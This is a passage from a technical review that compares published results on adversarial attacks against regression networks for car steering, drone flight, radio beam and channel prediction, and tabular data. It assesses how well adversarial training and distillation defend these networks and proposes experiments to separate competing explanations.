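| Gaussian noise | 4.21 | 7.43 | 5.90 |
| FGSM | not reported | 16.83 | 12.51 |
| Auto-PGD | 2.92 | not reported | 6.50 |
| CAP-Attack | 3.31 | 7.78 | not reported |
| Mixture of all four | 4.17 | 5.84 | 4.89 |

Chen and colleagues highlight the mixture, which reduced the Auto-PGD error from 34.45 to 5.84 metres, and conclude that adversarial training is a straightforward and effective defence. But training on random noise achieved 94% of that reduction and protected the network much better than training on FGSM examples did.

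The likely reason is that the tests reused frames altered to fool the original network. Retraining changes the weights, so a perturbation fitted closely to the old ones may stop working, whatever the new training data contained. Someone with access to the retrained network could compute new perturbations, and these results don't show how well those would work. At longer distances, the adversarial examples did reduce the error further. With the car 20 to 40 metres ahead, the Auto-PGD error was 8.43 metres without retraining, 6.83 after training on noise and 2.91 after training on the mixture.

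In the same study, the network trained on the mixture underestimated the distance by 43.04 metres on average when the car was 60 to 80 metres ahead and the frames contained only random noise. A driver-assistance system that made this mistake might brake hard on an open road. Chen and colleagues take the result as evidence that the defence harms long-range accuracy in general. In the same distance range, however, the average errors under the three real attacks were all below 1.5 metres. It would be odd for a network to cope with those attacks and fail so badly on mild noise, so the figure may be an isolated failure or a misprint. Overestimates and underestimates also cancel out in these averages, so a small average error does not guarantee accurate predictions.

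### How far do the steering results generalise?

The experiment by Deng and colleagues has 147 citations in Scopus, but few studies have repeated it closely. The most similar is *Preventing Adversarial Attacks on Autonomous Driving Models* (Sajid, Anam and colleagues, 2023), which also applied five attacks to three driving models and compared four defences. Its main result is an accuracy of 95%, not an attack success rate, so it cannot be used to check the figures above.

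The original results come from one dataset and three networks that take a single frame as input. Deng and colleagues estimate that their networks would have ranked sixth to eighth in the Udacity competition. They left out the top three entries because those take video as input, which the attacks and defences were not designed for. A network that uses several frames might steer more steadily under an attack that varies from frame to frame. There is less reason to expect this benefit against a universal perturbation, which is the same in every frame. Zhang and colleagues have since shown that universal perturbations can disturb newer driving networks, but they were developing an attack rather than evaluating a defence.

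Other changes to a steering network can also make it more robust to gradient-sign attacks. *Enhancing Accuracy and Robustness of Steering Angle Prediction with Attention Mechanism (2022)* describes steering networks with attention modules, which give some parts of an image more weight than others. The modules improved robustness to FGSM and PGD by up to 54% on one network and 56% on another, without adversarial training or distillation. If a change of architecture can do this, a lower IT-FGSM rate after retraining is weak evidence for any particular defence.

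These experiments all score predictions on recorded images, whereas a real car's next image depends on how it has just steered. Suppose an attack succeeds on 10% of frames and the camera records 20 frames a second. If the errors are spread evenly, the car receives two bad commands each second and may correct itself in between, but if they all come in the same bend, it may leave the road. *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning (2025)* therefore evaluates attacks on complete driving systems in CARLA, a driving simulator, and measures outcomes such as how much of the route the car completes and how often it leaves its lane.

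Dinashi (2026), in the master's thesis *Adversarial Robustness of Modular Autonomous Driving Agents for Lane Keeping*, applied this kind of test to adversarial training. The system detects the lane, then passes the detected lane and the camera image to a steering network. Attacks on the steering network quickly made the simulated car fail, while attacks on the lane detector needed much larger perturbations to do comparable harm. Adversarial training made the steering network much less sensitive to attack and consistently improved the car's safety in the simulator. This is the best sign so far that the defence can improve driving as well as error scores. However, the attacks were FGSM and PGD, from the same gradient-sign family as IT-FGSM, the only attack that adversarial training had weakened in every earlier case.

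## Do drones, radio networks and other tasks show the same pattern?

Results from other regression tasks partly match those from the steering networks. On steering, adversarial training reliably weakened only the gradient-sign attack, distillation also had some effect on the optimisation attack, and neither stopped universal or generator-based attacks. On other tasks, adversarial training usually reduces the damage from gradient-sign attacks, and distillation works better than adversarial training against an optimisation attack on a drone. On radio data, the better defence depends on the size of the perturbation, and a distilled network can do worse under a weak attack than an undefended one. Few of these studies tested universal or generator-based attacks.

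### A drone under the optimisation attack

Tian and colleagues assumed that an attacker alters a drone's camera images as they travel over Wi-Fi. They defended DroNet with each method and then attacked it with OTA, their optimisation attack, which has to move the two outputs by a combined distance of at least τ. Marcello gives these success rates:

| Threshold τ | No defence | Adversarial training |
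|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100% | 98.21% |
| 0.25 | 99.93% | 97.61% |
| 0.5 | 98.45% | 92.15% |
| 0.75 | 93.66% | 87.63% |
| 1.0 | 89.15% | 81.32% |

Adversarial training lowered the attack success rate at every threshold, but always by less than eight percentage points. It helped most at τ = 1.0, where the attacker has to make a change as large as moving the collision probability from 0 to 1, but OTA still succeeded on four out of five images at that threshold.

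Distillation did better, but its effect varied greatly with the feature-matching weight λ. At τ = 0.25, where OTA succeeds 99.93% of the time without a defence, the success rates against the distilled networks were:

| λ | OTA success rate |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 96.71% |
| 0.1 | 61.24% |
| 0.5 | 73.50% |
| 1.0 | 82.88% |

All four distilled networks resisted OTA better than the adversarially trained one, though at λ = 0.05 the difference was less than a percentage point. Distillation also did better against the optimisation attack in the steering task. The best λ on the drone was 0.1, the same value Deng and colleagues quote for their Epoch network, but this may be a coincidence, given how much the effect of λ varies between networks. As with steering, 61.24% is the best of several results on the test images, so it probably overstates how well the defence works.

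OTA fails on an image when its search runs out of steps, which doesn't prove that no harmful perturbation exists. As with Opt on steering, the success rate also doesn't show whether a defence forces the attacker to make larger changes. Without a defence, the perturbations for τ = 0.25 averaged about 11% of the size of the image, but Marcello doesn't give this figure for the defended networks.

Distillation also took less time to train. It doubled the training time for a gain of up to 38.7 percentage points, while adversarial training quadrupled it for a gain of 2.3 points at τ = 0.25.

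Adversarial training may have done so little because OTA was too slow to produce enough training examples. If retraining took as long as the original training, about 8.3 of the 16.52 hours were left for making adversarial examples, which is enough for roughly 4,000 images at OTA's speed. Marcello also notes that the original paper is unclear about the conditions of adversarial training, so the value of τ used for the training examples is uncertain.

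All these defence results are for OTA. Tian and colleagues had also designed FNA, a fast attack that takes a single signed step. Without defence results for FNA, the drone experiments can't confirm the clearest finding from steering, that both defences weaken gradient-sign attacks.

### Aiming a radio beam

The radio studies have the opposite gap, since they rely almost entirely on gradient-sign attacks. Kuzlu and colleagues tested both defences on networks that help a base station with many antennas concentrate its signal on one user by adjusting what each antenna sends. Each network receives pilot signals from the user's device and outputs the numbers that set the beam.

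The data came from DeepMIMO, a generator that traces simulated radio waves through a model of a place. Kuzlu and colleagues used three such places:

- a street intersection at 60 GHz, with four base stations and 54,300 user positions
- a room with two conference tables at 2.5 GHz, with 64 antennas in the ceiling and 12,060 user positions
- a conference room and its hallways at 60 GHz, with two access points and 7,260 user positions

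The table gives the mean squared error for the 2.5 GHz room, in thousandths.

| Attack | ε | No defence | Adversarial training | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.03 | 0.60 | 0.14 | 2.58 |
| FGSM | 0.05 | 1.31 | 0.48 | 2.54 |
| FGSM | 0.08 | 2.29 | 0.99 | 2.55 |
| FGSM | 0.10 | 2.82 | 1.43 | 2.58 |
| BIM | 0.05 | 2.66 | 1.03 | 2.55 |
| BIM | 0.08 | 5.15 | 2.40 | 2.59 |
| BIM | 0.10 | 6.79 | 3.32 | 2.65 |

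Adversarial training reduced the error in every row, and it helped most against small perturbations. Under FGSM, it removed 77% of the error at ε = 0.03 and 49% at ε = 0.10. This is a better result than on steering, but the test was easier because training used the same attacks and perturbation sizes as the test.

The distilled network's error, by contrast, stayed near 2.6 thousandths whatever the attack or budget. It had the lowest error of the three networks against BIM at ε = 0.10. Against FGSM at ε = 0.03, however, its error was more than four times that of the undefended network and almost nineteen times that of the adversarially trained one. An operator who expects weak attacks, or none on most days, would lose accuracy by installing it. The flat error could come from real robustness or from a network that responds too little to its input.

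In Kuzlu and colleagues' table for this room, adversarial training had the lower error under all four attacks at ε = 0.08, and under FGSM it was still well ahead at 0.10. Distillation had the lower error only at the largest budget, and only against the iterated attacks. The table therefore doesn't quite support their conclusion that adversarial training is better for budgets below 0.08 and distillation is better from 0.08 upwards.

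Distillation compared more favourably with adversarial training in the two 60 GHz scenarios, where Kuzlu and colleagues report that the distilled networks had lower errors than the adversarially trained ones. At the street intersection, distillation reduced the error under BIM at ε = 0.10 from 11.9 thousandths to 5.6. In the conference room, it reduced the error from 5.1 thousandths to 3.8.

But in the conference room, neither defence was much use against weaker attacks. Under BIM at ε = 0.03, the undefended network had an error of 2.28 thousandths, while the two defended networks had errors of 2.35 and 2.49 thousandths. Under FGSM, the distilled network was slightly worse than the undefended one even at ε = 0.10, with an error of 3.58 thousandths compared with 3.51.

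Kuzlu and colleagues also attacked their undefended networks with budgets of up to 0.9, which raised the error to about 0.5 at the intersection and 0.2 in the two rooms. They tested the defences only against the weaker attacks, with budgets of up to 0.10. The error of 0.5 is about forty times as large as any in the defence results.

The four attacks also amounted in practice to two, one single-step and one iterated. On the undefended network in the conference room, BIM and PGD produced errors identical to six decimal places at every budget, and MIM's errors were within a few per cent of theirs.

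This work grew out of a smaller experiment. In *Adversarial Machine Learning Security Problems for 6G*, Catak, Catak and Moldsvor (2021) attacked a beam-prediction network with three hidden layers of 100 neurons, using only FGSM with ε up to 0.1. The attack raised the error about fortyfold, from 0.00021 to 0.00843, and adversarial training brought it back close to its original level. Catak et al. suggested that the same defence would work against other attacks. The later results support this for iterated gradient-sign attacks, though in the 2.5 GHz room adversarial training only halved the error at ε = 0.10, leaving it well above its level without an attack.

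### Estimating a radio channel

Catak and colleagues reported the most impressive figures for distillation in their 2022 channel-estimation study. They simulated 256 transmissions between one transmitting and one receiving antenna, varying the echoes, the speed of movement and the noise from one transmission to the next. They trained on 80% of the data and tested on the rest, so the test set comes from only about 50 transmissions. The undefended network and the student are the same size, with three convolutional layers each.

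The table shows the results at ε = 3.0, the largest budget, except for the Carlini-Wagner attack, which has no budget. The ratio is the study's "attack success ratio", the rise in squared error divided by the squared error under attack.

| Attack | MSE, no defence | MSE, distilled | Ratio, no defence | Ratio, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIM | 0.307 | 0.0292 | 0.904 | 0.066 |
| MIM | 0.324 | 0.0292 | 0.908 | 0.069 |
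| PGD | 0.317 | 0.0292 | 0.905 | 0.066 |
| FGSM | 0.234 | 0.0301 | 0.690 | 0.096 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.0298 | 0.0274 | 0.066 | 0.008 |

The iterated attacks multiplied the undefended network's error by about eleven, but raised the distilled network's error by only 5%. In these tests the two networks had almost the same error on clean signals, 0.0281 without a defence and 0.0279 with distillation, so a higher clean error doesn't explain the distilled network's small relative increase.

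This benefit is much larger than the one distillation gave the drone or beam prediction. Unlike Kuzlu's distilled network in the 2.5 GHz room, the student lost no accuracy under weak attacks. At ε = 0.1, though, a defence could do little to reduce the error, because BIM raised the undefended network's error by only about 1%.

The distilled network's error under BIM is 0.0292 at both ε = 0.5 and ε = 3.0. Allowing perturbations six times as large should raise the error at least somewhat, so either the defence is extraordinarily strong or the attack has stopped working for another reason. Catak and colleagues did not test adversarial training, so we can't tell from their data which of the two defences suits this task better.

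### A threshold set by the hardware

*Downlink Power Allocation in Massive MIMO via Deep Learning* (2022) deals with a task that has a built-in threshold for a successful attack. The network receives the positions of users' phones and outputs the transmission power for each one. An attack succeeds if the predicted powers add up to more than the base station's maximum total power.

The attacker falsifies each coordinate of the reported positions by up to ε. With ε = 0.5, presumably in metres, a phone appears to move by at most about 0.7 metres, which the authors consider small enough to escape notice.

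The study also measured how much the attacks reduced the total data rate per unit of bandwidth. The network reached 50 bit/s/Hz half of the time without an attack, 20% of the time under FGSM, and 18% under PGD. The typical loss was about 5 bit/s/Hz.

Simply rescaling the predicted powers so that they add up to the correct total recovered part of the loss. Combining rescaling with adversarial training reduced the loss under FGSM to about 1 bit/s/Hz, without visibly worsening performance on clean inputs. Some of that improvement comes from the rescaling rather than from adversarial training.

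Adversarial training may have worked well here partly because the network has few inputs. An attacker can change only two coordinates per phone, compared with tens of thousands of pixels in a camera image. Success on this task is therefore weak evidence that adversarial training would protect a camera-based network.

The authors left out distillation because attackers had already defeated it on classifiers. It is reasonable to suspect the defence for that reason, but the original version failed because of its softmax, which ordinary regression networks don't have.

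### Wine scores and building energy

Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness*, tested several forms of adversarial training on two small tables of data. The Wine dataset contains chemical measurements and quality scores, and the Energy dataset contains features of buildings and their energy needs. The networks have two hidden layers of 16 neurons and are Bayesian, meaning that each weight has a probability distribution instead of a single value, so each prediction comes with an estimate of its uncertainty.

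The attacks had an L2 budget of 2. The Wine dataset has 11 measurements per bottle, so an evenly spread attack could change each one by 0.6. If the measurements were standardised, as is usual, that is a large change of 0.6 standard deviations each. The table gives the RMSE for a 50-step PGD attack and for PGD+, which combines 25 steps of PGD with 25 steps aimed at maximising the network's uncertainty.

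| Training | Wine, clean | Wine, PGD | Wine, PGD+ | Energy, clean | Energy, PGD | Energy, PGD+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.75 | 15.19 | 22.47 | 2.32 | 8.55 | 9.73 |
| Conventional adversarial training | 0.76 | 6.46 | 8.60 | 2.41 | 6.26 | 8.59 |
| Mixture of random attacks (MIX) | 0.74 | 1.09 | 1.53 | 2.27 | 2.93 | 4.69 |
| Learned attacker (NN50) | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 2.25 | 3.71 | 5.91 |

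Wine scores run from 0 to 10, so an RMSE above 15 means the undefended network's predictions are typically off by more than the entire scale. Conventional adversarial training, which used batches of half clean data and half single-step adversarial examples, cut that error by more than half, but the predictions were still unusable.

The two other methods also perturb the training data but choose the perturbations differently. MIX draws at random from several types and strengths of attack. NN50 trains a second neural network to produce the perturbations and also leaves half the data clean. On Wine, the error of the network defended with NN50 rose only from 0.79 to 0.96 under the worst attack. MIX did better on Energy.

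These results suggest that how the adversarial examples are made can matter more than whether adversarial training is used at all. The choice of training attack made little difference on steering, but Deng and colleagues did not test anything comparable to MIX.

The Wine result looks less impressive next to a model that ignores the measurements and always predicts the average score. The quality scores have a standard deviation of about 0.87, so if Arce and colleagues kept the original scale, that model has an RMSE of about 0.87, which no attack can change. NN50 is slightly better than that model on clean data and slightly worse under PGD+. The Energy result is more convincing because the energy needs vary much more, with a standard deviation of roughly 10. MIX keeps its error below 5 under every attack tested, so it clearly still uses its input.

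PGD+ did much more damage than plain PGD, although half of its steps optimise a different objective. Unless PGD+ could make larger perturbations, plain PGD must have missed the worst case by a wide margin. A study that tested only plain PGD would have underestimated by more than 2 points the error that remained on Energy after conventional adversarial training.

### Choosing a defence for each input

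Drones also use regression to predict their own trajectory from a series of past measurements. For this task, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *DPAD*, built a system that adjusts its defence to the attack. It works in two steps:

1. A detector estimates how strongly someone has perturbed the input.
2. The system passes the input to a model suited to that strength, or to the original model if the input looks clean.

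This design addresses a problem seen in Kuzlu's results, where the network that performed best against a strong attack performed worst against a weak one. If the system can distinguish the two cases, it doesn't have to make the same compromise for every input.

The detector's estimates explained 94.3% of the variation in perturbation strength, up from 68.5% before the researchers added features from a statistical model of the data. On a dataset of drone deliveries, the full system reduced prediction errors under mixed attacks by about 80%, remained accurate on clean data and took 2.7 milliseconds per input. The paper's highlights give the reduction as "up to 80%", which would make 80% the best case rather than the typical one.

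The error left after an 80% reduction also depends on how much the attack raised it. If an attack makes the error ten times as large, the defended system still has twice its normal error. An attacker who knows about the detector could also look for a strong perturbation that it classifies as weak.

### Which attacks did each study try?

The studies used such different attacks that their results overlap only partly. The table lists the attacks each research group used against its defended networks.

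| Study | Task | Defences | Attacks on the defended networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deng and colleagues | Steering | Both | Gradient-sign, optimisation, universal, generator-based |
| Tian and colleagues, from Marcello | Drone flight | Both | Optimisation |
| Kuzlu and colleagues | Radio beams | Both | Gradient-sign |
| Catak and colleagues (2022) | Radio channel | Distillation | Gradient-sign, a version of Carlini-Wagner |
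| *Downlink Power Allocation in Massive MIMO via Deep Learning* | Transmission power | Adversarial training | Gradient-sign |
| Arce and colleagues | Wine and Energy | Adversarial training and variants | PGD and attacks on uncertainty |
| Zhai and colleagues | Channel feedback | Adversarial training | Generator-based |

Most of the attacks in these studies are gradient-sign attacks. Krishan, Mohapatra and Sengupta (2024) likewise used FGSM and BIM in their work on time-series forecasting. Both defences had already weakened these attacks on steering, so a good result against them is little evidence that the defences would stop the attacks that succeeded on steering. The channel estimator was also tested with a version of the Carlini-Wagner attack, but it barely affected the undefended network, so that test adds little evidence.

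None of the three radio studies from 2022 tested its defences against a universal or generator-based attack. But *Universal Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Power Allocation* (2021) had already shown how to build universal perturbations for power-allocation networks, including perturbations made on a substitute network.

*Adversarial Pilot Injection Against AI-Based CSI Feedback in FDD Massive MIMO Systems* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) fills part of this gap. In the system it studies, a phone estimates the radio channel from pilot signals, and a neural network compresses the estimate into a short string of bits. A second network at the base station reconstructs the channel from those bits. The attacker transmits a disturbance at the same time as the pilots, which corrupts the phone's estimate. Error correction doesn't help, because the estimate is already corrupted before it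 is compressed and the bits themselves arrive intact.

A generator network produces the disturbance from random numbers. It has information about the typical behaviour of the attacker's radio path, but not about the current channel or the pilots that the phone receives. The attack is therefore more like the universal attacks on steering than those that adapt to each image.

The attack was much more damaging than random interference. Zhai and colleagues divide the squared error of the reconstruction by the energy of the channel, so estimating a channel of zero would give an error of 1. With 40% of the energy of the legitimate pilots, the generator raised this error to 1.21, while random interference left it at 0.09.

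Zhai and colleagues alternated between training the generator and training the two feedback networks, so the networks were trained on new disturbances throughout. They then tested the defence adaptively by training new generators against the finished system. The defence still reduced the error by 2.40 to 3.79 decibels (42% to 58%) across six conditions. The training conditions matched the test conditions, so the gain might be smaller in an unfamiliar setting.

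That is more than adversarial training achieved against AdvGAN on steering, where the success rate never fell below 98%. One likely reason is that Zhai and colleagues kept renewing their training examples, whereas Deng and colleagues do not describe doing so. The choice of measure may also contribute, because a 58% cut in squared error reduces a typical deviation by only about 35%. A steering error of 0.72 would shrink to 0.47, and the attack would still count as successful at a threshold of 0.3.

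Even the largest reduction, applied to an error of 1.21, would leave an error of 0.51, more than five times the error that random interference causes in the undefended system.

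## Why do universal, generated and physical attacks get through?

On the steering networks, Opt_uni, AdvGAN and AdvGAN_uni still succeeded against both defences, usually on more than nine images out of ten. There are three plausible explanations. Deng and colleagues suggest that AdvGAN changes features the network relies on, such as lane markings. The attacks that got through may also have had larger perturbation budgets. Or adversarial training may have failed because it used fixed examples, while an attacker can build a new perturbation against the retrained network. More than one of these could be true, and the steering experiment did not distinguish between them.

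### Does AdvGAN change what the network needs to see?

Deng and colleagues argue that distillation only smooths the gradients that attacks such as IT-FGSM and Opt follow, whereas AdvGAN has learned which features influence the steering. As evidence, they note that AdvGAN's perturbations resemble lane markings.

Several of their results fit this account poorly. Opt_uni also follows gradients and uses the same optimiser settings as Opt, yet distillation weakened Opt and not Opt_uni. AdvGAN's generator also learns from gradients that pass through the driving network. IT-FGSM uses only five gradients per image, whereas the generator accumulates them throughout its training, so it can probably still learn from weaker ones.

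The transfer results also fit this explanation poorly. AdvGAN transferred worst of the attacks tested, with success rates between 0.1% and 2.5%, yet a perturbation that alters lane markings should work on all three steering networks, because the markings should matter to all of them. These rates may understate the shared weakness, since AdvGAN often passes the threshold only narrowly on its own network, but they don't support the idea that it exploits something all steering networks need.

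The explanation is more convincing given AdvGAN's large budget, because an attack can only redraw lane markings if its budget is large enough. Suppose white paint has a brightness of 0.8 and the road around it 0.4. With a budget of 0.3, an attacker can darken the paint to 0.5 and lighten the road to 0.7, which makes the road brighter than the line. With a budget of 0.01, the values only change to 0.79 and 0.41, and the line is almost as clear as before.

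### Thirty times the budget

AdvGAN could change each value by up to 0.3 and IT-FGSM by only 0.01, so in a linear network AdvGAN could move the steering thirty times as far. (The ratio would be six if the code for IT-FGSM moved each value by 0.01 at each of its five steps without limiting the total.)

This difference alone could make a defence look effective against one attack and useless against the other. The table shows the largest possible shift in a linear network for three levels of sensitivity, where sensitivity is the sum of the absolute gradients.

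| Sum of absolute gradients | Largest shift, ε = 0.01 | Largest shift, ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 40 (no defence) | 0.4 | 12 |
| 20 (sensitivity halved) | 0.2 | 6 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.3 |

Halving the network's sensitivity brings the weaker attack below the success threshold of 0.3 but leaves the stronger one at twenty times the threshold. To stop the stronger attack, a defence would have to make the network forty times less sensitive. The network would then give nearly the same steering angle for any two road images that differ by no more than 0.3 per pixel, which might include a straight road and a curved one.

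Real networks are not linear, but a larger budget still produces a much larger shift. When Wu and colleagues raised ε eightfold in their attack on a steering network, the average shift grew about fivefold.

Perturbation limits don't explain why distillation weakened Opt, however. Deng and colleagues state no limit per pixel for Opt or Opt_uni. Both use an optimiser that usually moves each value by no more than about 0.005 per step, so 100 steps could change a value by roughly 0.5, which is more than AdvGAN's limit. The difference probably arises because Opt is also designed to keep its perturbation small, so it tends to stop close to the threshold. Even a modest loss of sensitivity could then stop it from reaching the threshold within its 100 steps.

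### A universal attack with a small budget

With the same limit on perturbation size, a universal attack can't beat the best possible image-specific attack, because the image-specific attack could use the same perturbation. Yet Opt_uni succeeded far more often than IT-FGSM on all three undefended steering networks, so it must have used larger perturbations, searched more effectively, or both.

UniAda, the universal attack that Zhang and colleagues published in a journal in 2024 and online in 2026, shows how much the search matters. It targets three driving models that output steering and acceleration. It changes each pixel by at most 2 brightness steps out of 255 in simulated videos and 5 in real ones. Two steps is 0.008 on a scale from 0 to 1, less than IT-FGSM's 0.01.

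The table gives the average change in each model's output. "Iterated" is an image-specific attack that the researchers adapted from work on 3D object detectors. All the attacks on a given model had the same budget.

| Model | Steering, FGSM | Steering, iterated | Steering, UniAda | Speed, iterated | Speed, UniAda |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CILRS | 1.0° | 16.6° | 29.2° | 18.9 km/h | 22.3 km/h |
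| CILR | 0.7° | 13.3° | 25.6° | 15.0 km/h | 19.6 km/h |
| MotionTransformer | 1.1° | 2.7° | 3.5° | 1.5 km/h | 11.0 km/h |

On CILRS, UniAda moved the steering 29 times as far as FGSM with the same budget. FGSM takes one step, while UniAda makes 250 passes through the video. The iterated attack could have chosen a separate perturbation for every frame, so it scored lower than UniAda because it did not find the best ones. A universal attack does not need a large budget to work on an undefended network.

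UniAda is universal only in a narrow sense, though. Zhang and colleagues fitted each perturbation to one short video (15 to 66 frames) and tested it on the same frames, so an attacker would need to know the scene in advance. Opt_uni's task is harder because its single perturbation has to work across a whole dataset.

The effect also varied widely between models. UniAda moved the steering by more than 28 degrees on 45.4% of frames with CILRS, but by more than 3.5 degrees on only 33.5% of frames with MotionTransformer. MotionTransformer also takes in optical flow, a map of how each part of the scene is moving, and the attack left this input unchanged. A real system would normally calculate the flow from the altered images, so this apparent resistance might not hold in a real car. The researchers tested neither adversarial training nor distillation.

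Universal perturbations also work on networks that estimate depth. *Generalizable Data-free Objective for Crafting Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2018) describes an attack on two versions of Monodepth, which estimates a depth map from a single road image. The paper concludes that these regression networks are as susceptible as classifiers. Like the UniAda figures, this result is for undefended networks.

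Search effort also matters for image-specific attacks on regression networks. *Real-Time Evaluation of Autonomous Systems under Adversarial Attacks* (Mohan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) compares three models that predict a car's path from 97 numbers describing the car, its lane and nearby traffic. It does not compare defences. At ε = 0.05, single-step FGSM raised the error at the end of the path by 1.8 to 2.9 metres, and ten steps of PGD raised it by up to almost 8 metres.

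Part of that damage may come from the units. The attack could change every number by 0.05, whether it was a speed or the curvature of the lane. That is tiny for a speed in metres per second, but if curvature is in inverse metres, as is usual, adding 0.05 turns a straight road into a bend with a 20-metre radius.

### New attacks against fixed examples

The third explanation applies most clearly to Opt_uni. Offline training on a universal perturbation adds the same pattern, v, to every image. A linear network with one weight per pixel value only has to satisfy one extra condition, w·v = 0, to give the right answer both with and without the pattern. It could do so and remain sensitive in almost every other direction, so an attacker could find many other patterns that work.

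Training on fixed adversarial examples can't fully explain why these three attacks get through, because distillation uses no adversarial examples and also failed against them. It also doesn't explain why IT-FGSM became less successful, since the researchers probably rebuilt that attack against the retrained networks too.

The radio results of Zhai and colleagues give this explanation some support, though on a different task. The researchers kept renewing the disturbances during training, and their defence reduced the damage even from newly trained generators.

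### How to separate the three explanations

A single experiment could test all three:

1. Train four versions of each steering network: one without a defence, one with offline adversarial training, one with online adversarial training and one with distillation. Use three random starts for each, which makes 36 networks, as many as Deng and colleagues defended.
2. Use the same training attack and budget for the offline and online versions, so that they differ only in whether the examples are renewed.
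3. Run all five attacks at the same budgets, such as 0.01, 0.03, 0.1 and 0.3, and let each attack compute a similar number of gradients.
4. Test each defended network twice, once with perturbations made for the undefended network and once with perturbations built against the defended network itself.
5. Report the error on clean images and the average steering deviation as well as the success rate.

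Each explanation predicts a different pattern of results.

| Comparison | If altered features explain the failures | If budgets do | If fixed examples do |
|---|---|---|---|
| All attacks limited to 0.01 | AdvGAN still gets through | Both defences weaken AdvGAN and Opt_uni about as much as IT-FGSM | AdvGAN and Opt_uni still beat offline training |
| Online instead of offline training, same budget | Little gain against AdvGAN | Little gain against attacks with larger budgets than in training | A large gain against all the attacks |
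| Reused instead of rebuilt perturbations | Both get through | Both get through if the budget is large | Only the rebuilt ones get through |

The idea about lane markings needs one more test. An experimenter could stop the generator from changing any pixel on or near a marking, then compare its attack with that of a generator barred from changing an equal number of other pixels. If the markings are the weak point, the first restriction should weaken the attack much more.

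On present evidence, differences in budget and search effort best explain the gap between IT-FGSM and the other attacks. Fixed examples probably explain why training on Opt_uni did nothing to stop Opt_uni. The evidence for altered features is weakest, because it consists mainly of how one pair of perturbations looks.

### Training against a universal perturbation

Researchers have also designed adversarial training specifically for universal perturbations, originally for classifiers. With squared error in place of the classification loss, the objective for a regression network would be

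min over w of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of (1/n) Σᵢ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ + δ))² ]

In ordinary adversarial training, the maximum is inside the sum, so each input has its own δ. Here it is outside the sum, and all the inputs share one δ.

For a linear model, this change makes little difference. If the model's errors average zero, the worst universal perturbation raises the mean squared error by ε²‖w‖₁². Image-specific perturbations add the same amount plus 2ε‖w‖₁ times the average absolute error. If a model has an RMSE of 0.1 and normally distributed errors, and an attack can shift its output by at most ε‖w‖₁ = 0.3, the universal attack raises its mean squared error from 0.01 to 0.10 and image-specific attacks raise it to about 0.148. Both kinds of training penalise the same quantity, ‖w‖₁. Any extra benefit of universal training must therefore come from the nonlinear behaviour of real networks, or from a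 training attack that is closer to the test attack.

In *Playing the Game of Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, Pérolat, Malinowski and colleagues (2018) trained image classifiers on a growing collection of universal perturbations. After every few thousand training steps, they built a new perturbation against the current network and added it to the collection. They tested the network on the newest perturbation before training on it.

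On CIFAR-10, with perturbations of up to 16 brightness steps, their method provided robustness, but ordinary adversarial training did not. They attribute this failure to the perturbations being larger than usual, which again points to the budget as the cause. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, their network was almost as accurate under perturbations of up to 8 steps as on clean images.

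*Universal Adversarial Training* (2018) describes a method that needs less computation. It updates one shared perturbation alongside the network's weights, taking one simple step for each small batch of images. Steps along the sign of the gradient produced more robust networks than ordinary gradient steps.

Later tests showed that the robustness of the method that needs less computation was fragile. In *Meta Adversarial Training against Universal Patches*, Metzen, Finnie and Hutmacher (2021) attacked classifiers with a universal patch that covered about 14% of each image. They tried four versions of the attack, including one that started from random noise and one from a piece of a real image. The table gives the classifiers' accuracy.

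| Training | Clean images | Patch started from noise | Worst of the four attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 55% | 3% | 2% |
| Image-specific adversarial training | 57% | 6% | 6% |
| Universal adversarial training | 49% | 41% | 9% |
| Meta adversarial training | 59% | 56% | 53% |

With universal adversarial training, accuracy was 41% against patches that started from noise, but 9% when the attack started from a piece of a real image. Testing only noise-started patches would have made the defence look fairly successful.

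Meta adversarial training, which Metzen and colleagues introduced, keeps a collection of 1,000 patches. At each training step, it takes patches from the collection, improves them with five attack steps against the current network, trains the network on the results and updates the collection. This requires about as much computation as ordinary adversarial training. The researchers warn that a network easily overfits to a single patch, even one that changes during training. The risk is greater with fixed examples like those from Opt_uni.

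They also tested a traffic-light detector, using patches that covered only 0.45% of the image. With ordinary training, the patches reduced a standard detection score from 0.41 to 0.09. With the best version of their method, the score under attack was 0.38. A detector outputs the positions of objects as well as their labels, and this score doesn't separately measure how well the method protected the positions.

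The method could be adapted to regression fairly easily. Metzen and colleagues give each patch a target class to keep the patches varied. A steering version could instead give each patch a target shift, such as 0.3 to the left or 0.5 to the right. The steering, drone and beam-prediction groups did not try this, and it is unclear whether anyone else has. Zhai and colleagues again have the closest regression result.

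### Fog and the limits of a pixel budget

Many changes a camera might record don't fit within a small per-pixel budget. Fog alters nearly every pixel by a large amount, and a patch can completely replace part of the scene.

A small patch can have a large effect on a linear network. Suppose it covers 2% of the image and changes each value there by 0.5. The total change is the same as if every value in the image changed by 0.01. If the steering depends equally on all pixels, the two attacks shift it by the same amount. But if the covered area accounts for 20% of the network's sensitivity, the patch shifts the steering ten times as much as the image-wide change does. Training against small changes everywhere does not specifically reduce the network's dependence on one area.

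*A Little Fog for a Large Turn* tests adversarial training against changes of this size. The researchers trained a generator to turn clear road images into foggy ones, with an additional loss that rewarded it for changing the predicted steering angle. The root-mean-square difference between the foggy images and the originals was about 55 brightness steps per pixel, or 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1. Nearly half of the ten people who judged the fog found it realistic enough compared with photographs of real fog.

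Retraining on foggy images reduced the average steering deviation by about 90%. It fell from 1.81 to 0.17 radians for the AutoPilot network, or from about 104 to 10 degrees of steering-wheel angle, and from 1.88 to 0.20 radians for the Comma.ai network. Deviations still varied widely after retraining, with standard deviations of 0.4 and 0.7 radians, so some images must have caused much larger errors than the average.

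This looks far better than the result for AdvGAN, which still succeeded at least 98% of the time after adversarial training, but probably because the fog test was easier. The training and test fog came from the same method, and the paper reports no test with a fog generator retrained against the hardened networks. If the main weakness of adversarial training is that it uses fixed examples, it should work much better against a familiar generator than a retrained one.

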